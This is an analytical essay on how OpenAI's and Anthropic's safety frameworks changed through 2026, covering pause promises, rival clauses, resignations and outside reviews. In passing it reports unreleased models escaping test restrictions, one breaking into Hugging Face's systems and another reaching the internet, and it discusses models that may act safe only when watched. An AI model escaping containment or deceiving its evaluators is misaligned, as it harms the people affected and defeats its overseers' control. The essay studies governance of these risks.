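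The new method is better science, but it is harder for outsiders to hold the company to it. "Medium" was a defined point on a published scale, so an outsider with the test results could have argued that a model exceeded it. Under the new method, the advisory group and the chief executive judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so an outsider can disagree with them without being able to show that they broke a rule.

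OpenAI dropped persuasion because it now tracked only risks that met five criteria, including that the harm be severe, measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) described this as a change from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. In 2023, OpenAI had defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and called it a potential weapon for controlling nation states.

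The subject came back a year later because of legislation. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers "harmful manipulation" and defines severe harm as starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law and so remain voluntary.

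Some of the other changes made the framework easier to apply quickly. OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, so it made automated evaluations the standard and slower studies optional. The Decoder pointed out that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

In December 2023, a month after the failed dismissal of Altman, OpenAI promised that its directors would receive documentation "without needing to proactively ask". A smaller change in the 2025 version is that this promise is gone. The board's safety committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports, but directors must first know there is something to ask about. Helen Toner had complained that the chief executive gave the old board inaccurate information about safety.

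### The clause on rivals

The most disputed addition in 2025 allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards for that kind of capability, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

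The clause makes part of the framework a conditional commitment. Fortune reported criticism of it and quoted a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards lose much of their value once an equally capable model without them is available. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents few attacks by refusing to help, while defenders lose a useful tool.

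That reasoning is sound for a single capability at a single moment, but it gives the least careful company a great deal of influence. If a rival releases a High model with no safeguards, almost any safeguard is "more protective" than the rival's, so this condition rules out very little. The condition on overall risk also gets easier to meet, because the rival has already raised the risk and OpenAI's contribution looks small by comparison. Two companies that both followed the clause could not lead each other to drop all safeguards, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company with no such rule could lower the minimum for both.

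The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is the strongest part of the clause, because it lets critics examine OpenAI's evidence about the rival and causes the company some embarrassment. OpenAI did less for its compute pledge, which it never publicly adjusted or accounted for.

### The pauses of August 2026

In 2023 OpenAI illustrated its framework with a hypothetical case in which new tests project that a model will reach critical cyber capability within six months, and the company stops training it until safeguards have reduced the risk. A similar case arose on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if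 it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The pause was partial, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, since work that met the requirements could continue.

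On 18 August, OpenAI published a second announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cites the evidence about Astra and a separate incident that summer in which another unreleased model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and put its largest training run on hold. The company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building.

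These pauses are the best evidence that the framework has constrained OpenAI. The company gave up training time on one of its most advanced models after tests against a threshold it had written down years earlier, although nobody had reported any harm from Astra. The new monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, so the expense is built into each run, a protection the Superalignment team's compute never had.

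It is less clear that OpenAI did everything it had promised. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. By that practice, Astra counted as Critical, and OpenAI should have halted its development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it did so on 7 August, when it listed isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the announcement contains no Critical standard to compare the list with. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced the rewrite 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached that level.

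The Hugging Face breach counts more heavily against the company. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A framework that bases safeguards on measured capability fails when the measurement is too low, even if staff follow it faithfully.

A further delay may have followed in the autumn. Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of a model, apparently GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The report is a short, AI-assisted item from a radio station and doesn't connect the delay to any threshold, so it adds little to the evidence from August.

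### Robinson's part in the framework

Robinson published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in early October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. OpenAI did not say who wrote either version of the framework, and descriptions of his job vary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says Robinson led transparency work on the safety team. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on TechCrunch, says he led the writing of the safety reports for major launches.

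Robinson's own account is the most specific. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn translated long passages of his essay in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. In one passage, he says that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, presumably the April 2025 version, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He is describing his own importance, but he did so in a national magazine, where dozens of former colleagues could have contradicted him. It is therefore reasonable to treat him as the lead drafter of the 2025 version, though his claim does not cover the 2023 one.

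The launch reports, or system cards, matter here as much as the drafting because OpenAI uses them to tell the public which thresholds a model has reached and what safeguards it has added. Robinson helped write the rules and then supervised 12 of these reports, which are the main public record of how the company applied those rules.

### Robinson's argument

OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". It developed ChatGPT this way, and Robinson accepts that the company "has thrived by trial and error". But he argues that the method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", because OpenAI has to see a problem before it can fix it.

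Robinson then writes that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". A chatbot's mistake might embarrass the company, whereas agents with the skills of expert hackers could shut down a hospital's computers. His evidence is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach and they soon failed again. In the later case, a monitor raised the alarm, but the training run continued for two and a half hours until a person stopped it. He also mentions that Anthropic had accidentally switched off some of its own protections.

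He argues that a failure may at some point be too large to recover from. He cites Paul Christiano, a researcher whose work Anthropic drew on for its first safety framework. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September and warned of a serious risk that AI will cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control in the very near future. If that is right, a company cannot rely on learning from the next accident. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) took its headline from this part of the argument.

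Robinson concludes that AI companies should work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person pressing the wrong button cannot cause a disaster. He says that at OpenAI he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air, running a reactor safely or preventing a financial collapse, and he proposes that AI companies borrow much more from the industries that have this experience. He also proposes that, before building significantly stronger systems, they develop the science needed to make sure a model behaves safely when nobody is watching, since today's tests may not distinguish a safe model from one that is pretending to be safe.

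Ifeng (2026), another Chinese news site, reports that he agrees with other departing employees that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, but thinks the problem is cultural and goes deeper than particular rules or new laws. He describes the staff as brilliant and always sprinting, seldom with time to consider a major change. He doesn't expect such a company to slow itself down, so he thinks the pressure for safety has to come from outside.

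These last two claims are in some tension. Outsiders can't easily change how a company's engineers feel about deadlines, but they can impose inspections, licences and penalties. Nuclear plants and airports are careful partly because regulators can close them. Robinson's comparison therefore supports binding rules more strongly than his emphasis on culture suggests.

### How the argument applies to the framework

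Robinson's criticism applies partly to his own document. In 2023 OpenAI said its experience with iterative deployment had improved its safety work, and the 2025 version lists gradual release to wider groups of users as a possible safeguard. But that version also contains an early form of his objection. OpenAI notes that past releases are a useful guide to existing risks, but that entirely new risks may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

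The treatment of drills is more awkward for Robinson. Nuclear operators and airlines rehearse emergencies, and in 2023 OpenAI promised to do the same at least once a year. It said the drills should test how the organisation would hold up under "the pressures of our business or our culture". The 2025 version, whose drafting Robinson led, downgraded them in favour of continuous testing of safeguards. He may have opposed that change and lost, as Metzinger did in Brussels, or he may have come to value such practices later. In either case, his version dropped a measure aimed at the weakness he now describes.

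Robinson's essay repudiates the framework because he rejects a method it relies on and says OpenAI cannot exercise the caution it is meant to produce. His repudiation is less direct than Leike's, which concerned a specific shortage of compute. In the passages that Bot Mutiny and Wallstreetcn quote, Robinson mentions the framework mainly to explain who he is, and he does not say that its thresholds are wrong or that OpenAI broke a particular promise.

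### Replies to Robinson

OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny. That hardly answers him, since he had said himself that the company improves its safeguards after each problem. OpenAI could have given a better answer by citing the Astra pause, when it acted on a test result before anyone had reported harm from the model. The pause is a counterexample to the claim that the company learns only from failure, though not a clear one, because the Hugging Face breach had happened shortly before and may have made the company more cautious.

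Wallstreetcn reports that several former executives and researchers shared Robinson's concern, and that the essay set off a fierce argument about whether the industry should speed up or slow down. The case for gradual release is stronger than his summary suggests. A company that releases each modest improvement finds out what goes wrong while its systems are still fairly weak. Aviation also became safe partly by investigating crashes. If a company held everything back until it was confident, the first serious failure could involve a much more powerful model and a public with no experience of it.

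The dispute is about whether failures stay small enough to learn from. Gradual release was designed for problems that appear among users, but the Hugging Face breach happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the model to anyone. Releasing a model slowly does not limit harm it causes inside the laboratory or from there, so the events of 2026 support Robinson on this point.

The nuclear comparison is weaker because engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave and decide where to put extra layers of protection, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model. Procedures borrowed from nuclear safety may therefore guard against the wrong faults. Robinson seems to recognise this, because he calls for new science before stronger systems in his second proposal.

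Some readers attacked his motives instead. Ifeng quotes one who wanted anyone who quits an AI company over conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Another joked that Robinson had earned enough from AI to speak freely about it. His wealth may explain why he could afford to resign, but it doesn't affect whether trial and error guarantees failures.

### Losing the people who apply the text

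A framework that relies on judgement depends on the people who apply it. Someone has to notice that a test has become too easy, remember why the drafters set a threshold where they did, and object when a colleague interprets "sufficiently minimize" loosely. If those people leave, the company can apply the framework less strictly without changing its text.

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework gave many of these people a role. The Preparedness team was to run the evaluations, keep a scorecard of risks, forecast new dangers and send a monthly report to the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board. Other teams were to help, including Superalignment, which OpenAI closed five months later. The 2025 version mentions neither team. It assigns oversight to the advisory group and "the safety organization leader", and makes the chief executive responsible for providing the resources. The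 advisory group's members serve one-year terms, although the chief executive can reappoint them.

A company can reorganise a team without abandoning its work, and the tests that led to the Astra pause show that OpenAI still had people able to run them and leaders willing to act on the results. But the 2025 wording no longer gives an identifiable group the duty to report on a schedule. Directors and employees have therefore lost a signal they had under the 2023 text, when a missing monthly report would have shown them that something had changed.

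Robinson was another of these people to leave. On 10 September, Wallstreetcn reports, he was still advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency. Less than a month later he had left. His exit came days after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though TechCrunch reported no connection. It also came within seven weeks of the announcement that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Robinson, who says he led the drafting of the old rules and who knew from 12 launches where they had been hard to apply, will not be there to defend or correct them in the next version.

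## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its designers' reasons for changing it

At Anthropic, unlike at OpenAI, one of the people who devised the original safety framework led the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, the evaluation group then called ARC Evals. He did not work for Anthropic when it adopted the first version of its policy that September. He began advising the company on the policy about a year later, joined full-time in January 2025 and started pressing for a fundamental change the next month. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which no longer included the promise to pause that had set the policy apart.

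### The promise to delay

The 2023 policy consisted mostly of one rule: if a model had capability X, Anthropic had to delay training or release until safeguards Y were in place. For example, before releasing a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to be able to block such requests and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic calls these "conditional, or if-then" commitments, but the condition was what its own model could do, so the promise in the main text was unilateral.

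In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". But the policy allowed an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how this exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency. In the second version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also try hard to persuade the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional, in principle, on what its rivals did.

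In 2026 Anthropic changed the policy under its general power to revise it, rather than under the exit clause. It said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says it led the company to switch on stricter safeguards in May 2025. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky agrees that without the promise, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The work needed help from busy people in many departments, and a published goal gave someone the authority to insist on it. He is less sure that the promise improved security. The company put a lot of effort into limiting how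 fast data could leave its network, to make a model's weights harder to steal, and he worries that it neglected more routine protections against a wider range of attacks.

### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause in training and release | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals | Strict safeguards by default, with a footnote allowing weaker ones if rivals lack them | Weaker safeguards by default, with stricter ones if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |
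| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
| Plans for more capable models | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are not "hard commitments" |
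| Public account of risk | System cards and, in 2025, one report on safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

Anthropic now sets out its own plans alongside its recommendations for the industry. The recommended standard at the threshold for automated research is that a developer should make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, including thieves backed by a major state and the company's own chief executive. Anthropic's plans for the same threshold are mostly a list of tasks. It will fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, test its models' behaviour, and publish what it finds. A company could complete every task and still have a model that fails the recommended standard. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that it cannot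 guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to keep its May 2025 safeguards whatever its competitors do, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic must also explain in its Risk Reports why it decided to go ahead with a model. If part of the reason is that competitors' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

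Anthropic would still pause in some circumstances, but fewer than before. It has promised to follow its recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Williams and Freund add a second circumstance, when Anthropic is clearly ahead of other developers. In any other situation, the company decides whether to pause, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would do so even if it could not meet its remaining unilateral commitments. Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, which he has written down privately, but he does not believe he can state them precisely enough to make a rule.

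Anthropic published version 3.1 on 2 April 2026. Version 3.2 followed on 29 April and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps the industry recommendations, the roadmap, the Risk Reports and the appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky starts from the claim that the danger to the public depends on all developers, and Anthropic can make only its own models safer. This is true, but a company may still have a duty not to add to the danger, just as a factory that cannot clean up a river alone may have a duty not to pollute it.

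Karnofsky's argument also depends on Anthropic's claim that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful developers. That company would also lose its influence on safety research and policy. Karnofsky rejects the common comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a general slowdown but nobody wants to slow down alone. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders do not want a slowdown at all and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

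He also doesn't expect a pause to work as a warning. Anthropic would have to stop when it could no longer show that a model was safe, which may be long before it could convince anyone that the model was dangerous. He thought the company would have looked alarmist in the political climate of early 2026.

This part of the argument is much stronger against a pause of years, during which Anthropic could well lose its position, than against a pause of a few weeks. Karnofsky had a very long pause in mind. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the old policy was widely understood to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need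 help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirement in time without stopping development, or nearly stopping it, potentially for years.

Karnofsky argues that when crossing a threshold has severe consequences for a company, the company has an incentive not to declare it crossed. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached one of the later thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work, while a finding that it fell just short would have let work continue. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to reach the convenient conclusion, although he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable judgement. The pressure matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for biological weapons. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests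 are not good enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies were finished.

This threshold avoidance is a serious flaw in any policy where the company that a bad result would penalise also grades the test. A company can fix it by removing the penalty, or by keeping the penalty and letting somebody else grade the test. Karnofsky wants outside review but thinks it was too untried in February 2026 for a firm commitment. Few organisations have both the expertise and the independence, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety groups and may become major donors to them. A reviewer who had seen the company's secrets could also criticise it unfairly, and Anthropic would struggle to reply without revealing them. These are reasons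 to introduce outside grading carefully, but they do not show that Anthropic had to give up the pause.

Finally, Karnofsky argues that hard promises distort planning. Anthropic had set its later requirements by asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them. He says staff preparing for them could gamble on desperate projects, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements never took effect. He compares this to running a race, where a runner does better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. This is a good argument for the roadmap but a weaker one for dropping the pause, since companies in other industries have both annual targets and absolute limits. Karnofsky thinks two sets of goals would have left Anthropic's teams unsure which to follow.

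Karnofsky also insists that the original policy was never as binding as people thought. This seems at odds with his account of the pressure it created, unless the pressure came from people's belief that it was binding. Staff and outsiders took the promise to pause seriously, and Anthropic built the classifiers to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it. By correcting that belief, Anthropic also gave up some of what had made the policy effective. Karnofsky accepts that some of the pressure may be lost but hopes that more realistic goals will make up for it.

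Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company's success. His claim that it would be pointless for one company to pause alone therefore needs support from someone without that stake. His description of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments is more credible because it reflects badly on his employer.

### What Karnofsky wrote earlier, and what his colleagues say

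Critics have compared the argument with what Karnofsky wrote when he was promoting the idea. In 2023 he was excited that such policies might create wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions, even among people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and he hoped this would lead to well-enforced regulation. In 2024 he described if-then commitments as promises to delay development or release when safeguards were not ready. He also suggested that companies include an escape clause in case a less careful developer came close to overtaking them. His earlier writing supports his statement that he never relied on companies to stop voluntarily.

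METR's original proposal gives less support to Karnofsky's view that version 3.0 was a normal revision of an early draft. It allowed a company to carry on despite unacceptable risks if others were racing ahead, but only after the company had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Using this exception would have meant publicly admitting to an immediate danger. Under version 3.0, a company in the same position explains in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public. Karnofsky now thinks the old wording was based on an assumption that tests would give much clearer answers than they do.

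Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took charge of the policy in October 2024. When version 3.0 came out, he told Time that he did not think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead. Kaplan emphasized competition, whereas Karnofsky says the main reason was to correct flaws in the policy's design. Anthropic's announcement gives three reasons: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

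Another Anthropic researcher, who had publicly defended the policy in 2023, says he always expected it to work by turning into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so he accepted a new version that relies on transparency instead. He may have given up on regulation too early. By the end of November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for restrictions on AI development were growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift.

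### The objections

The most personal complaint is that people had relied on the promise. One critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. Others say people chose careers partly because of it. Karnofsky replies that this is probably partly true, but that he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. It is reasonable to ask for specifics about private conversations, but this is less convincing as a defence of the company, because the words "public commitment" were in the policy itself. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding.

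Other critics had said since 2023 that the promise was empty because Anthropic could rewrite it. They thought a pause had always depended on whether the company's leaders considered it a good idea. Karnofsky answers that changing the policy took him a year of hard work, so it is wrong to say the company could revise it at any time. But the delay came from inside Anthropic. The people who had relied on the promise had no vote, and the board and the Trust, which did have a role, allowed the change. This failure differs from that of OpenAI's compute pledge because Anthropic could follow its own procedure exactly and still drop the commitment. The procedure did ensure that Anthropic dropped it openly and gave its reasons.

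Williams and Freund at first worried about losing the pause but came to see the change more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use the exit instead of pausing, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more information. They prefer the third option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty is better than a promise nobody expects a company to keep.

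They might have considered a version in which independent evaluators decided when a threshold had been crossed, or one in which Anthropic promised a pause of limited length. They make the more modest suggestions that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its roadmap, or required the board to approve any model above a certain capability. What happened to OpenAI's compute pledge suggests that a promise of staff or money would also need published accounts.

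Williams and Freund's sharpest criticism is that, under the new commitments, Anthropic sets its own goals, decides whether it has met them, and chooses what to remove from its reports before publication. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and the company considers the report "significantly redacted". Until outside review becomes routine, they write, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky hopes that observers will compare companies' reports and that companies with weaker reports will be embarrassed into improving them, but he does not claim that the text forces anyone to write a good report.

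Williams and Freund also say that if no single company can solve the problem, as Anthropic's main argument holds, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind all of them. In early 2026, its efforts seemed to fall short of what that argument implies. Karnofsky agrees that the public can't leave AI safety to the companies. Some readers were frustrated to find this admission deep in a long document arguing that a company should have more flexibility.

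### METR's reviews and the threshold declared in November

The new reports had their first serious test in October 2026, when METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

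The review counts in favour of Karnofsky's design, because an outside group saw non-public material and published an unflattering verdict. It also confirms the worry about companies assessing their own work, because Anthropic's conclusion held up but Anthropic expressed more confidence than its evidence supported.

The second test concerns Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about its models once bad news no longer forced it to stop. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited for firmer evidence, so the declaration fits his prediction.

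Anthropic's candor has other possible explanations. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a securities filing, which gave Anthropic a legal reason to be candid. Five days earlier, METR had also published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That is close to the threshold of two years' progress in one, although the two measures differ. METR also found that the August report had understated the acceleration. By then Anthropic had been free of the old pause requirement for six months, so removing that penalty was evidently not enough to make its reports accurate.

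### The training delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, from November to January. He said Anthropic did this because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

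In September, Amodei (2026) had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was now speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models show how alignment goes wrong, so researchers could now make good use of extra time.

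Anthropic had refused to promise in advance that it would pause alone, but it had never ruled this out, so the delay only appears to contradict what the company said in February. Karnofsky had written that a lone pause might be justified in future. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the September essay, quotes the company as also saying earlier in 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would only "change who the front-runner is". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but distinguishes this from slowing down enough to proceed safely.

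The decision is harder to reconcile with two of Karnofsky's other claims. He did not believe a policy like this one would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own, and he argued that doing so would mostly help less careful rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Amodei is right, Anthropic voluntarily gave up a large part of its lead, and a limited promise to do so would have been realistic.

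But he may be overstating the sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is holding back one training run, while the research that improves later models continues. Lifland thinks these estimates are slightly low, but even the full six weeks is much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the risk.

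Another measure sounds smaller but may matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

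In substance, Anthropic did in November what it had promised in 2023. It judged that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and waited, but this time no published rule required it to. Outsiders could not have demanded the delay in October, and they cannot check in January whether the company has reached its higher standard, because Amodei's announcement did not define that standard measurably. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, describes the general problem in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not. He also doubts the strategy of leading by example. He believes that even the best company's safety measures are "woefully inadequate", so rivals who copy them will not be safe either, and Anthropic speeds up the race by staying in front.

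Anthropic has gone further on outside checks than version 3.0 required. In September Amodei committed the company to giving a team of independent evaluators, such as METR's, roughly the access an employee has, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators had started work by November. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei's November essay partly meets the first objection, since he asks for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every leading company and let the government block dangerous models.

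### How rivals responded

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, slowed down before Anthropic did, although Karnofsky claimed that competitors would exploit a slowdown. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, who had been shaken by the Hugging Face breach, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after another model got round security controls and reached the internet without permission.

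*The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, and that Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously. The White House pushed back at first but later issued an accord on superintelligence that, by Amodei's account, recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. A few hours after Amodei announced his delay, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

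These reactions suggest that the leading American companies were closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky thought in February. They said they wanted a slowdown and complained that going first would put them at a disadvantage. But OpenAI slowed down because its own models had broken out of their restrictions, not because Anthropic had set an example. Endorsing an essay also doesn't commit a company to anything. Karnofsky never named the companies he had in mind, and they may not have been the ones that endorsed the essay. Amodei himself estimates that Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, so a pause of the length Karnofsky feared could still give them the lead.

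The 2023 policy had a clearer influence on other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. They fear that some of these companies will now use version 3.0 as an excuse to drop their own promises to pause without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

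## What departing safety staff say and how far it can be relied on

Karnofsky explained his reasons for changing Anthropic's policy while he still worked there. The public more often hears from people as they leave, in a resignation letter or posts on X. Six such departures drew wide attention between 2024 and 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Joshua Achiam left OpenAI, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after an earlier job at OpenAI. None of the six named a broken safety promise when he left.

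### The six statements

| Person and role | Left | Reason stated | Specific commitment named | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI | Not on leaving; later, a safety review shared with Microsoft | Protection for employees who warn the public |
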